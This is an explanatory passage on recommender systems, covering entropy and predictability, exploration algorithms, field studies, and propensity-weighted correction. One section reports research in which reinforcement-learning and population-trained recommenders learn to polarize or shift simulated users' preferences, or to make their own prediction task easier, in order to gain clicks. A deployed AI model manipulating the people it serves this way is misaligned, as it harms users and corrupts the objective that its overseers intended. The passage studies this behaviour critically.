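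One person's clicks can have higher entropy than another's and still be easier to guess. Someone who divides their clicks equally between two topics has an entropy of 1 bit, and the best guess is right half the time. Someone who gives 80% to one topic and splits the rest equally among three others has a slightly higher entropy, 1.04 bits, but the best guess is right 80% of the time.

*On the Accuracy Limits of Sequential Recommender Systems* (2026) links entropy to prediction accuracy by converting entropy into an equivalent number of equally likely options. An entropy of 0.85 bits corresponds to 2^0.85, or about 1.8, options, and a guess among 1.8 equally likely options would be right 56% of the time. This is a minimum, and the best guess in the example does much better.

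An older method uses Fano's inequality to calculate the maximum possible prediction accuracy. For an entropy of 0.85 bits, this maximum is 85% with four topics and about 95% with 1,000. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025), a review, notes that this method systematically overestimates predictability, and that a recommender may have hundreds of millions of items, whereas studies of people's movements typically involve only hundreds of places.

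Predictability also depends on the order of clicks. If someone reads about the four topics in strict rotation, the entropy of the topics' shares is 2 bits, but a system can always predict the next topic from the last one.

### How the same log can arise without a change in taste

A log in which 85% of clicks go to politics does not show that anyone's preferences have changed. The table gives three ways a person could respond to 1,000 posts.

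| Situation | Posts shown: politics / each other topic | Chance of a click: politics / each other topic | Clicks: politics / each other topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal interests, even feed | 250 / 250 | 20% / 20% | 50 / 50 |
| Equal interests, feed mostly politics | 850 / 50 | 20% / 20% | 170 / 10 |
| Strong interest in politics, even feed | 250 / 250 | 68% / 4% | 170 / 10 |

The last two rows have the same click total. In the second row, however, the person still likes all four topics equally, and filling the feed with politics gains the platform no clicks, since the total is 200 either way. The platform guesses the topic of the next click correctly more often only because it chose most of the topics itself, and it is no better at predicting whether the person will click on a given post.

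The platform gains only in the third case, where showing nothing but politics would raise the total to 680 clicks. The first step of Russell's argument therefore needs a qualification, because someone who ignores every post is perfectly predictable but produces no clicks. A system that maximizes clicks benefits from users who have a strong, dependable interest in something the platform can supply.

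A feed can narrow even when no human is using it. *PersonaAct* (2026) describes software agents that imitated different kinds of user on new accounts at the Chinese video site Bilibili. As the agents browsed, the videos they were offered became less varied, and the entropy of the categories fell. Some decline is expected, because a system with no data on a new account has little basis for favouring one category.

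People may also click with their future feed in mind. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) reports an experiment in which small changes in wording, with no change to the algorithm, significantly altered users' behaviour. Someone who enjoys all four topics might avoid political posts to stop the system from sending more of them, which would make their log look narrower even though their interests hadn't narrowed.

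Recommendations may still change people. Tech Policy Press cites experiments in which Facebook influenced the emotions in people's posts by altering the emotional tone of their feeds, and raised voter turnout by showing a message at the top of the feed. Repeated exposure could have a larger effect than a single item, or a few people could respond much more strongly than the rest. But the Facebook experiments did not test whether a feed makes people more predictable.

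### Planning ahead and predicting the next click

Whether training rewards a system for changing people depends on how far into the future the training objective extends. Suppose a person clicks on 30% of travel posts and 20% of angry political posts, but after seeing three of the political posts becomes absorbed and clicks on 50% of the rest. Ten travel posts would get 3 clicks on average, and ten political posts would get 3 × 0.2 + 7 × 0.5 = 4.1. A system that maximizes clicks over all ten posts will therefore show political posts, while one that maximizes only the chance of the next click will show travel every time, because the first three political posts are each less likely to be clicked.

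Reinforcement learning trains a system of the second kind. It usually multiplies a reward k steps ahead by γ^k, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. At γ = 0, only the next click counts. If the example continued indefinitely, showing politics would be the better strategy whenever γ exceeded about 0.69.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, simulated a political content recommender that used Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning. The recommender consistently learned to polarize the simulated users with its early recommendations, because later recommendations that matched their new views succeeded more reliably.

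People's opinions can affect their clicks without appearing in a system's data. In an example from the paper, two students, Alice and Bob, click on the same three articles about student politics. Alice clicks because she is interested in politics, and Bob because his friends appear in the photographs. The system's records of the two are identical, but an article about national politics is more likely to interest Alice. A system can still learn that certain early recommendations lead to more clicks later, without any information about why.

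In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues simulated users who chose less randomly, and were therefore easier to satisfy, when they held certain preferences. A recommender trained with reinforcement learning moved users towards those preferences more than a system that looked only one step ahead, and it achieved a higher engagement score (7.49 compared with 5.71). The researchers built these easier preferences into the simulation, and they acknowledged that nobody had yet measured how much manipulation occurs in practice.

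A system trained only to predict the next click has no such reward, but it can still narrow what people see and do. If the angry political posts had attracted 35% of clicks from the start, such a system would have shown them immediately, and the person would still have become absorbed. In Jiang and colleagues' theory, too, accurate short-term prediction speeds up the drift to extremes.

This makes Russell's explanation hard to distinguish from a simpler one. In a reply to zdgroff, a commenter called reallyeli suggested that people click on extreme content, so the system shows it to them, and they become more extreme as a side effect. The commenter proposed making an algorithm choose between an item that people are likely to click on now and one that gets fewer clicks but makes those who do click more polarized. If the algorithm consistently chose the second item, that would be evidence for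 Russell's explanation, because the algorithm would be giving up clicks now for more clicks later.

Training a system to ignore the future is also harder than it sounds. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies this problem with a simple test. A model has to guess two random numbers that average zero, so its best immediate guess for both is zero. But if it guesses above 0.5 for one, the other becomes exactly zero next time, which makes it easy to predict.

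Models with ordinary training almost never took advantage of this. Population-based training, which trains many copies at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best, changed the result. Copies that happened to guess above 0.5 then had easier numbers to predict, so they scored better and were copied more often. With large populations, the models often learned to make their task easier, although each was still trained only on its immediate error.

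In a second test, the model could choose to lose some reward now and gain more at the next step. Q-learning with γ = 0 should ignore that later gain, but in three of five runs it chose the sacrifice 80% to 90% of the time. Because it tended to repeat its choices, a sacrifice often came just after another one. The earlier sacrifice had raised the reward, but Q-learning mistakenly attributed the increase to the current one.

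Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news recommender in which showing an article always increased interest in its topic, and users who disliked what they saw came back less often. Population-based training improved accuracy faster and changed users' interests faster and further. The extra change appeared only among models with more than 60% accuracy. The researchers built the influence on users into the simulation, so the result is evidence about training methods rather than people. They also tried moving the copies between separate groups of users, so that no copy would benefit from users it had changed. This worked in the two simple tests but failed in the news simulation.

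According to Kasirzadeh and Evans, Facebook and other large platforms have begun to use reinforcement learning. Training can therefore reward some deployed systems for changing people, but this does not show that any of them has learned to do so, or that changing people works better than learning their existing tastes.

### Extreme views, boredom and people who leave

Russell's example of political extremes is open to doubt, because people with more extreme views are not necessarily easier to recommend content to. Tech Policy Press reports that strong partisans seem to engage with content from the other side more than moderates do. In one study, visitors to white supremacist sites were twice as likely as visitors to Yahoo News to visit the *New York Times* site in the same month. Many people also have little interest in politics.

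But the argument doesn't depend on politics. A platform would benefit just as much from a user who reliably watches cooking videos, and a partisan who reliably clicks on infuriating articles from the other side is predictable too. People could therefore become more predictable without becoming more extreme, so this defence keeps the claim about predictability but gives up the more alarming one about extremism.

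Boredom is a more general problem for the argument. In Liu and colleagues' model of satiation, repetition lowers enjoyment, so a system that kept showing one topic would lose clicks. *Recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment boring, new research suggests* (Dolan, 2026) describes another theoretical model, in which very accurate recommendations become dull over time and a little randomness helps people find new tastes.

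Boredom limits how narrow a profitable feed can be, but people's clicks on a varied feed can still be predictable. A system that learned how soon someone tires of each topic could rotate the four topics at the right pace and predict nearly every click.

Boredom also doesn't seem to curb some behaviour. *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory* (2026) looked for signs of addiction, which in economics means that past consumption increases the desire for more. The signs were stronger and lasted longer in a log of about a million short-video interactions by 10,000 volunteers than in data from other kinds of recommendation, such as shopping advertisements. This is limited support for Russell, because a feed that offers more of what people watch could produce a similar pattern even if their desires stayed constant.

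Platforms also want people to return. The researcher Jonathan Stray told Tech Policy Press that most large platforms, if not all, select content mainly by engagement. But *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) describes how Netflix moved from users' ratings to their engagement and eventually to retention (whether they keep subscribing). A recommender that narrowed people's interests could hurt retention, since the Spotify listeners with the narrowest tastes were the most likely to leave.

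A recommender can also become more accurate by losing the users who are hard to predict, but this lowers retention. Suppose a platform has 100 users and shows each of them one post. Half click 85% of the time and half click 25% of the time, for an average of 55%. If 40 of the less predictable users leave, the average rises to 75%, although nobody who stayed has changed. But the number of clicks falls from 55 to 45, so a platform that counted total clicks or subscribers would notice the loss.

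But a retention target also rewards longer-term effects than a click target does. If a strong interest keeps someone coming back for months, training for retention rewards the system more for creating that interest. People may also return without being satisfied. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue that platforms wrongly infer what people want from what they do, when many users seem to regret the time they spend. How people respond therefore determines whether a retention target encourages variety or dependence.

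### What researchers have measured

There is very little direct evidence on whether people become more predictable when they use a recommender. *Limits of Predictability in Top-N Recommendation* (2023) calls the research on predictability in recommender systems tiny, and much of that research concerns how accurate a system could be, not whether its users change. Recent studies that follow people over time mostly measure the variety of what they watch or share, and they lack a comparison group without recommendations.

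The study closest to a direct test of Russell's claim provides some evidence against it. Wang and Chang (2026), in *Modest Algorithmic Mediation can Maximize Topical Diversity in Hybrid Human-AI Systems*, followed 18,076 Twitter users who retweeted members of the US Congress in every year from 2014 to 2018. Twitter introduced an algorithmically ranked timeline in 2016. The average entropy of each user's retweeted topics (using natural logarithms) rose from 0.839 in 2014 to 1.310 in 2017 and was 1.309 in 2018. On average, the topics of users' retweets therefore became more varied and harder to predict.

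But the users also retweeted far more, an average of 43 times in 2018 compared with 13 in 2014, and small samples understate entropy because they miss some of a person's interests. Wang and Chang approximate this shortfall as (K − 1)/(2n) for K topics and n retweets. With their 21 topics, it is about 0.77 for 13 retweets and 0.23 for 43. The additional retweets could therefore have raised measured entropy by 0.54, more than the observed rise of 0.47. The approximation is crude for samples this small, but the data provide only weak evidence that people's interests broadened, and they don't suggest that interests narrowed either.

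Wang and Chang also simulated a feed that mixed posts from accounts people follow with posts chosen by an algorithm. On a scale from 0 to 1, average diversity rose from 0.57 with no algorithm to a peak of 0.61 when the algorithm supplied about 12% of posts, then fell to 0.36 when it supplied all of them. If real feeds behave this way, an algorithm could make people's behaviour more or less varied, depending on how much of the feed it supplies.

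Studies of short videos are just as inconclusive:

- *A Large-scale Dataset with Behavior, Attributes, and Content of Mobile Short-video Platform* (2025) tracked how many categories people watched over seven days. Its measure of narrowing stayed stable for active users and rose for those who watched fewer than three videos a day. The measure compares each person with the median user, so people who watch very little can look narrow simply because they have had few chances to try other categories.
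- *Evaluating Cognitive-Behavioral Fixation via Multimodal User Viewing Patterns on Social Media* (2025) plots how concentrated viewing became for three users. It rose for two of them and stayed fairly stable for the third.
- *Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025) found that TikTok recommended less popular videos to people over time, while the time they spent on the app increased. Their viewing was narrow within a session but covered many more topics in the long run. TikTok may simply have learned their tastes better.

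In *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?*, Rystrøm (2023) set out to test the theory that companies make preferences harder to change so that users become more predictable. The study used about 51 million Amazon book ratings from 1998 to 2018. Its measure, Barrier-to-Exit, adds up a person's ratings in a category, such as thrillers, between a point when their interest is unusually high for them and a later point when it is unusually low. The more ratings between the two points, the higher the barrier.

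After adjusting for how active people were, Rystrøm found that the barrier rose by 1.8% a year, which would add up to about 43% over 20 years. But the measure can be calculated only for people whose interest fell, which left 50,626 of roughly 15 million users. The data therefore exclude people whose interest never fell, and the theory would predict that the most strongly affected people are in that group. Amazon's customers and catalogue also changed greatly over those 20 years, and the study has no comparison group.

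Rystrøm also cites a 2014 study of MovieLens by Nguyen and colleagues that did compare users who followed the recommendations with users who didn't. The variety of films fell slightly over time, but less for those who followed the recommendations. Users chose for themselves whether to follow them, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

The randomized experiments at Spotify and Netflix avoid that problem, but they measured diversity, not how accurately a model could predict the same people later. zdgroff suggested testing this more directly by giving one group of people a recommender and another group none, then putting both in the same environment and checking whether the first group had become more predictable. For a fair comparison, the researchers would need to show both groups the same randomly chosen posts at the end and train a new model on equal amounts of data from each.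 Otherwise the first group could seem more predictable only because the recommender had already collected more information about them.

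## Exploration and randomized exposure

A recommender that always shows the items it currently ranks highest can stay wrong indefinitely, because it collects no data on the items it has ruled out. The usual remedy is exploration, which means showing items whose appeal is uncertain to collect data on them, even though this lowers expected clicks in the short term.

### How a best guess gets stuck

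Suppose item A has a true click rate of 0.5 and item B has one of 0.6. After ten showings each, A has five clicks and B has four. An item with B's click rate gets four or fewer clicks in ten showings about 17% of the time. A greedy system, which always shows the item with the highest average so far, now shows A. A's average settles near 0.5, while B's stays at 0.4 because the system no longer shows it.

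If A gets so few clicks by chance that its average drops below 0.4, the system tries B again. The probability that this ever happens is about 35% from this starting point. Otherwise, the system shows A forever and loses an average of one click in every ten showings.

With less data, the system may never correct its mistake. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) describes a system that starts by showing each item once. If the better item gets no click and the other gets one, the better item's average is 0 and the other's can never fall that low, so the system never shows the better item again. For A and B, this would happen 20% of the time.

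Starting with more data helps less than one might expect. The chance that every early showing of the better item fails shrinks exponentially with the number of showings (*Bandit Social Learning*, 2023). For B, the chance of ten failures in a row is about 1 in 10,000. But B only has to do slightly worse than A in its early showings for a greedy system to favor A. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) summarizes proofs that greedy systems get stuck with substantial probability even when they start with many samples of each option.

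Now suppose the system picks at random between the two items in 5% of showings. Even if it keeps favoring A the rest of the time, B gets about 250 of the next 10,000 showings, which is enough to estimate B's click rate to within about 0.03. The system would usually correct itself much sooner, because at its true click rate B needs only about ten more showings to bring its average up to 0.5, and it gets those in about 400 showings overall.

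Greedy systems do not always need exploration. If the system knew that the two click rates added up to 1.1, learning that A's rate is 0.5 would reveal that B's is 0.6. Slivkins and colleagues prove that greedy learning succeeds in the long run when the true click rate of each inferior item is enough to identify it as inferior. It can fail when there is a "decoy", a false set of click rates that matches the true rate of the item on display. Without the known sum, rates of 0.5 for A and 0.4 for B are a decoy, because no amount of data on A would contradict them.

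Personalized recommenders fall between these cases. When the system shows an item to one person, it learns something about similar people and items, and differences between users bring some variety without deliberate exploration. Slivkins and colleagues find that greedy learning succeeds in one standard personalized model, where click rates are a linear function of users' features, if users are varied enough. It fails in almost every case in a more flexible model.

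### Three ways to explore

Researchers study this problem as a "multi-armed bandit", named after a gambler who chooses between slot machines with unknown payouts. Three algorithms are standard. In each, n is the number of times the system has shown an item.

- **Epsilon-greedy:** With probability 1 − ε, show the item with the highest average. With probability ε, pick any item at random.
- **UCB (upper confidence bound):** Show the item with the highest value of average + √(2 ln t / n), where t is the total number of showings so far.
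- **Thompson sampling:** For an item with s clicks and f showings without a click, draw a random number from the Beta(s + 1, f + 1) distribution, which describes the click rates consistent with that record. Show the item with the highest draw.

Suppose items A and B have each been shown ten times, with five clicks for A and four for B. Epsilon-greedy with ε = 0.05 shows B next with probability 2.5%. UCB adds the same bonus of 0.77 to both click rates, so it shows A first. After four more showings of A with two clicks, A's score is 0.5 + 0.67 = 1.17 and B's is 0.4 + 0.80 = 1.20, so UCB shows B next. With the original counts, Thompson sampling draws from Beta(6, 6) for A and Beta(5, 7) for B, and shows B if its draw is higher, which happens 33% of the time.

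*A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017) compares Thompson sampling with greedy selection in 10,000 simulations of three items with success rates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Greedy selection did not always settle on the best item. After 1,000 rounds, Thompson sampling was choosing the best item in the great majority of simulations.

Exploration gives users some worse recommendations, and the three methods spread these differently over time. Once epsilon-greedy has found that B is better, it still shows A in 2.5% of cases. That is 250 showings in 10,000, which lose 25 clicks, and 25,000 showings in a million. UCB would show A about 900 times in the first 10,000 but only about 2,500 times in a million. Thompson sampling would show it a few hundred times in the first 10,000 and only a few hundred more after that. Constant random exploration therefore loses few clicks over a short period but many over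 a long one, unless the system reduces ε as it learns.

Slivkins and colleagues point out that exploration burdens current users, who see the poor items, mainly for the sake of later ones, which some may consider unfair. On Kuaishou, people watched an average of 34% of a normally selected video and 13% of a random one, so making 5% of the feed random would lower average viewing by about 3%. In Jiang and colleagues' simulations, exploration slowed the drift of interests to extremes but did not prevent it when the catalogue was fixed.

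### Exploring for a particular person

The contextual versions of these algorithms take account of who is looking. LinUCB, from *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (2010), describes each user by a list of numbers x and estimates a matching list of weights θ for each article. The article's score is

x·θ + α√(xᵀM⁻¹x),

where M is the identity matrix plus the sum of xxᵀ over everyone who has already seen the article, and α sets the size of the bonus.

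The bonus is large for kinds of people who have rarely seen the article, because the system has more to learn from showing it to them. Suppose x is (1, 0) for football fans and (0, 1) for keen cooks, and the article has been shown to 99 football fans and 3 cooks. M then has 100 and 4 on its diagonal, so the square root is 1/√100 = 0.1 for a football fan and 1/√4 = 0.5 for a cook.

Contextual Thompson sampling replaces the bonus with a random draw of θ that varies more where the data are sparse. Contextual epsilon-greedy shows each user the article with the highest predicted click rate for them and occasionally picks one at random. LinUCB's first test used Yahoo's front page, which highlighted one of four articles from a pool that editors refreshed every hour. Yahoo also showed some visitors random articles, and *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation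 Algorithms* (2010) used those records to test new algorithms fairly.

### When exploring isn't worth it

A news article may be out of date before the system can benefit from what it learns about the article. If a greedy system has a 65% chance of staying with A, the worse option, the expected loss is about 13 clicks over 200 showings, but 6,500 over 100,000. *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits* (Zhou, Li and Wang, 2026) argues that designers often give too much weight to the distant future. Preventing the system from ever getting stuck requires continued exploration, which can lose more clicks than occasionally getting stuck.

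An alternative is a greedy system that scores items by (s + α)/(n + β), where s and n are an item's clicks and showings, and α and β are imaginary clicks and showings added to them. Suppose both are set to 10. Item A, with five clicks in ten showings, starts at 15/20 = 0.75, and item B, with four in ten, starts at 14/20 = 0.70. If A then gets three clicks in six more showings, its score drops to 18/26 = 0.69, and the system shows B again. In simulations over fixed periods, well-tuned versions matched or beat Thompson sampling.

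This is a weaker case against exploration than the title suggests, because the imaginary clicks themselves make the system try B again. The analysis also counts only clicks within the period. A recommender can use data on today's articles to train the model that ranks tomorrow's, so the benefits of exploration may outlast the articles.

### Helping users find new interests

Showing random items is a slow way to learn what one person likes when the catalogue is large. If someone sees 400 videos a day and 5% are random, it would take at least 500 days for the random videos to cover 10,000 topics. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Values of User Exploration in Recommender Systems*, tested more selective methods on a commercial platform with billions of users. They took it as established that exploration reduces the system's uncertainty, and studied whether it also helps people discover new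 interests.

The recommender used reinforcement learning to choose from 10 million items. The first method, entropy regularization, adds a term with weight α to the training objective to reward the system for spreading its choices more evenly. The second method multiplies the reward by four, but only when a user enjoys an item from a topic they haven't engaged with in the past seven days.

| Method | Accuracy on past data | Topic diversity | Serendipity | Enjoyment in the live test |
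|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 0.070 | 0.784 | 0.037 | Baseline |
| Entropy regularization (α = 0.5) | 0.053 | 0.861 | 0.033 | Slightly worse |
| Extra reward for new interests | 0.063 | 0.860 | 0.044 | Better |

Topic diversity is the share of pairs of recommended items that come from different topics. Serendipity is the share of recommendations that the user enjoyed and that came from a topic new to them. Both methods raised topic diversity to the same level, but only the second improved the platform's measure of user enjoyment.

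Chen and colleagues suggest that serendipity caused the difference. That is plausible, but the second method was also more accurate than the first, and the study compares only a few systems. Another version, which rewarded new content providers instead of new topics, raised provider serendipity by 11.5% on past data but had no clear effect on enjoyment in the live test.

A standard offline test would have wrongly rejected the second method, because the method was less accurate than the original system on past data. This error is to be expected, since the test favours the system that collected that data.

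Over six weeks, users who received the extra exploration engaged with more topics each week than the control group, and the gap widened. Some increase was likely because the system's reward favoured new topics, but the increase is still good evidence that a recommender trained on its own users' responses does not have to narrow what they consume. These users also returned to the platform on more days.

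In a third test, Chen and colleagues added a marker to each user's history for items that had been new and enjoyable, so that the system could follow up on them. More casual users (those active on one to four days in a fortnight) became regular users than with the second method alone. This benefits the platform, but people can come back more often without being more satisfied.

### Why ordinary tests undervalue exploration

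An ordinary A/B test gives one group of users the new system and keeps the other group on the old one. If both systems train on data from both groups, the test can miss part of the new system's effect. When the new system adds exploration, the test can detect the less relevant recommendations its users see but miss the value of the data they generate, because that data can also improve the old system.

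Suppose half of users get the 5% random choice between A and B, while the other half always get the model's top-ranked item. Data from the exploring group soon show that B is better, and the shared model starts ranking B first for everyone. The control group's click rate rises to 0.60, but the exploring group's rises only to 0.5975 because it still sees A in 2.5% of showings. Comparing the two groups would suggest that exploration lowers clicks, although both would have stayed at 0.50 without it.

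An experiment on exploration can keep its groups from influencing each other by training a separate model for each, as in measurements of the feedback loop itself. For new items, the platform could also split the catalogue and make each half available to only one half of the users. Otherwise, a song that exploration made popular in one group could spread to the other through its play counts. Both designs leave each model with less data, so they may understate what exploration could achieve across the whole platform.

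### Language models that suggest what to try

Exploration algorithms usually learn from the same logs as the rest of the recommender. A model trained to predict which new interest a user will adopt can learn about an interest only when the system has already introduced someone to it. If nobody who watches gardening videos has seen one about pottery, the log contains no evidence that these viewers might like pottery.

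*LLMs for User Interest Exploration in Large-scale Recommendation Systems* (2024) describes an attempt to get around this on a short-video platform with billions of users. A language model receives two groups of videos that represent a user's past interests and suggests a new group, from which the ordinary recommender chooses videos. Because the model receives only two groups at a time, 1,000 groups would make about 500,000 pairs, few enough to compute all the suggestions in advance. In live tests, the recommendations were more novel and of better quality than those of existing models, including a contextual bandit designed for exploration.

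A language model may propose interests that sound sensible but don't appeal to the platform's users. *User Feedback Alignment for LLM-powered Exploration in Large-scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) therefore adds a second model to align the suggestions with users' feedback. Both models are versions of Google's Gemini. This again improved novelty and quality in live tests. The suggestions still come from outside the feedback loop, but the selection among them now depends on how the platform's users have responded inside it.

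*LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale* (2026) shows how small the effects can be. Its system writes descriptions of each user's existing interests and of others worth exploring, then uses one of each for every request. In a test lasting over 30 days, the number of topics users engaged with rose by 0.04%, and the number of users with several lasting topics rose by 0.03%. If users engage with 50 topics on average, the first increase is one extra topic for every 50 users. The baseline was a full production system, so these figures measure the gain from adding personas, not the total value of exploration.

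*Modeling User Exploration Saturation* (2026) defines "exploration saturation" as the point beyond which more exploration no longer improves a user's experience and may worsen it. This point differs between users, so a single exploration setting could bore some and annoy others.

### A sleep campaign that increased late-night viewing

A platform can also explore by accident, as in the sleep-reminder campaign that Luo and colleagues studied on a Chinese short-video platform with more than 400 million daily users. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded the reminder videos. From April 29 to May 6, 2022, the platform boosted these videos between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10% of its users, with at most one boosted reminder each.

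The analysis compares 100,000 of these users with 100,000 from the control group. About 18% of the first group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the second. The average user gets about 400 videos a day, so the boost directly changed at most one of roughly 3,200 recommendations per user over the eight days. Yet late-night use rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%. These averages cover the whole group, most of whom never got a reminder. For people who received one because of the campaign, the estimated increases are 93% and 13.5%.

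The effects outlasted the campaign, as weekly figures show.

| Week | Late-night use | Total use |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign week | +13.8% | +2.1% |
| 1 week later | +6.9% | +0.9% |
| 4 weeks later | +5.0% | +0.9% |
| 8 weeks later | +3.6% | No clear effect |

The lasting rise in late-night use is well supported, since even the last figure is almost four standard errors from zero. The evidence on total use is weaker because the estimates after the campaign week are only about two standard errors from zero and could be partly chance.

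### The inaction zone

Luo and colleagues attribute this to the system having shown some users too few celebrity videos to discover their interest in them. In their model, changing the feed also has a cost, such as retraining, so the system changes it only when its estimate of a user's interest has moved by more than a threshold. Below that threshold, in the "inaction zone", the system keeps its current policy even though that policy is wrong.

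Suppose the ideal feed for someone is 30% celebrity videos, the system's estimate is 10%, and the system changes the feed only when that estimate moves by more than a threshold of five percentage points. If routine data close a tenth of the gap, the estimate rises to 12% and the feed stays the same. If a campaign produces enough data to close half of the gap, the estimate rises to 20% and the system changes the feed. The new feed suits the user better, so they watch more, and the feed stays in place after the campaign ends.

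This is the greedy trap with an added threshold. Platforms that retrain constantly may have no such explicit rule, and Luo and colleagues do not treat the cost of updating as a literal engineering cost. But a ranking cut-off can have a similar effect, because a video's score can rise without moving it high enough in the list for people to see.

### Did the algorithm learn?

Luo and colleagues did not observe the system's internal estimates, so the evidence that it learned is indirect. Their strongest evidence is that, after the boost ended, the system tended to give a larger share of recommendations to those of the 38 categories that had often appeared in celebrity fans' feeds before the experiment. Live-stream viewing, which the short-video recommender does not control, did not change. This counts against the idea that the reminders simply made people fonder of the app.

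In almost every category, users also became more likely to watch the videos the system recommended. If the reminders had worked as advertisements for celebrities, this increase should have been greatest in categories related to those celebrities. Luo and colleagues found no such significant relationship and concluded that the system had become better at choosing videos within each category. But the estimated relationship was positive, so the reminders may still have had some advertising effect.

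Other results fit the explanation less well. Celebrity videos' share of recommendations rose by only 1.5% during the campaign and 0.6% over the next eight weeks, while gaming videos' share rose by 3.9% in both periods. Luo and colleagues class games as related to celebrity entertainment, but if the system had detected an interest in celebrities, the share of celebrity videos should presumably have risen most.

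It is also unclear how one video could have given the system so much new information. Users in the control group already received about eight celebrity videos a day and played three of them. Even the 20% of users with the least exposure received roughly three a day. The system therefore had regular evidence of how users responded to celebrity videos, although the reminders may have differed from those videos in some important way.

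The model predicts that the system should learn most about users for whom its estimate was furthest off. Luo and colleagues expected these to be people with moderate earlier exposure to celebrity videos. The estimated changes were largest for them, at 1.1% and 1.7%, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant, so they add little support for the prediction.

A change in viewing hours could explain some of the shift between categories. If people watch more gaming and anime late at night, a group that stays up later will have more of both in its feed, even if the system has learned nothing new about its members. Staying up late could also become a habit that lasts for weeks.

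The randomized design makes the rise in use credible, and the changes in recommendations make it likely that the algorithm played some role. The evidence that the algorithm discovered a hidden taste for celebrities is much weaker. A better test would stop the system from learning from the reminders for some treated users. If their late-night use still rose for weeks, that learning could not be the main cause. Another group could receive an ordinary video with the same boost to test whether the celebrities mattered.

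The same recommender learned from both groups' data, so what it learned from the treatment group may have affected the control group's recommendations. Luo and colleagues therefore consider their estimates conservative. They expect the spillover to be small because only 10% of users were in the campaign and each person's feed depends mainly on their own history.

### Whose goal exploration serves

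If the algorithm did learn from the reminders, exploration worked as intended but defeated the campaign's purpose. The system scored videos by predicted actions such as watching, liking and sharing, weighted to reflect the platform's business goals. Luo and colleagues' description of the score doesn't include sleep as a benefit. Better information about users therefore helped the system keep them watching, regardless of the videos' message.

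The message itself may have worked for a few people. Among those who had not used the app late at night in the week before the campaign, late-night use was about 2% lower in the treated group, but this difference could easily be due to chance. Luo and colleagues suggest that platforms could use similar campaigns to discover neglected interests, but acknowledge that doing so conflicts with the aim of reducing use. A platform that wanted people to sleep would have to change what the system optimizes, for example by giving no credit for viewing after 1 a.m.

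## Correcting logged data with propensities

Exploration improves the data a recommender will collect. A platform can also correct the data it already has by giving more weight to responses that its system was unlikely to collect. The weights come from propensities. A propensity is the probability that a particular user's response to a particular item entered the log, which depends on what the system showed and what the user chose to look at or rate.

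### Why dividing by the propensity works

Suppose 500 fans of a film would rate it 5 and 500 other people would rate it 1, so the true average is 3. The old recommender shows the film to 90% of the fans and 10% of the others, and everyone who sees it rates it. The log then holds 450 ratings of 5 and 50 ratings of 1, which average 4.6.

Inverse propensity scoring divides each logged rating by its propensity, adds up the results, and divides by the number of people, including those who never rated the film. Here that gives

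(450 × 5/0.9 + 50 × 1/0.1) / 1,000 = (2,500 + 500) / 1,000 = 3.

Each rating from a non-fan has a weight of ten, so it represents the person who gave it and nine similar people who never saw the film.

In general, let r be a person's rating, p its propensity, and O a variable that is 1 if the rating is in the log and 0 if not. The estimate for N people is

(1/N) Σ O·r/p.

O equals 1 with probability p, so its average is p, and the average of O·r/p is p·r/p = r. Each person therefore contributes their true rating on average, so the estimate is unbiased. Dividing song A's clicks by its displays, as in the earlier two-song example, is the special case in which everyone has the same propensity.

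Survey statisticians used this method long before recommender systems existed. In *Recommendations as Treatments*, Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016) applied it to matrix factorization, replacing r with the model's prediction error so that training gives more weight to the kinds of rating that are rarely logged. Chaney and colleagues followed the same general idea when they briefly tried reweighting training data.

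### Where the weights fail

If the old system never showed the film to non-fans, the log contains only ratings of 5. Weighting can't recover the missing ratings, and the formula gives 2.5 because it counts the non-fans' ratings as zeros. A recommender that always shows each user its 20 top-scoring items has this problem with almost the whole catalogue. Correction therefore needs some randomness in what people see, which exploration can supply.

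Very small propensities make the estimate noisy. If the system had shown the film to 1% of non-fans, about five ratings would represent 500 people, and one more or one fewer rating would move the estimate by 0.1. Its standard deviation would be about 0.23, compared with 0.08 when 10% of non-fans see the film.

Platforms often have to guess the propensities, too. If the platform in the example guessed that 20% of non-fans saw the film, it would estimate an average of 2.75, and if it guessed 5%, it would estimate 3.5. Guessing half the true propensity produces twice as much error as guessing double. Guessing is hardest when people choose what to rate, because they tend to rate things they like. The propensity then depends on the rating itself, which is missing for anyone not in the log.

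### Three ways to steady the estimate

Statisticians have several modified versions of the formula.

- **Clipping** sets a minimum propensity τ: (1/N) Σ O·r / max(τ, p).
- **Self-normalization** divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of people: Σ(O·r/p) / Σ(O/p).
- **Doubly robust estimation** starts from a model's predicted rating r̂ for everyone and uses the log to correct it: (1/N) Σ [r̂ + O·(r − r̂)/p].

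The table applies them to the film, whose true average is 3. In every column, 450 fans see it.

| Method | 50 non-fans see it | 60 non-fans happen to see it | 50 see it, but the platform assumes a propensity of 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average of the log | 4.60 | 4.53 | 4.60 |
| Inverse propensity scoring | 3.00 | 3.10 | 2.75 |
| Clipping at τ = 0.2 | 2.75 | 2.80 | 2.75 |
| Self-normalization | 3.00 | 2.82 | 3.67 |
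| Doubly robust, good predictions (4.8 for fans, 1.4 for others) | 3.00 | 2.96 | 3.10 |
| Doubly robust, poor predictions (4.6 for everyone) | 3.00 | 2.64 | 3.90 |

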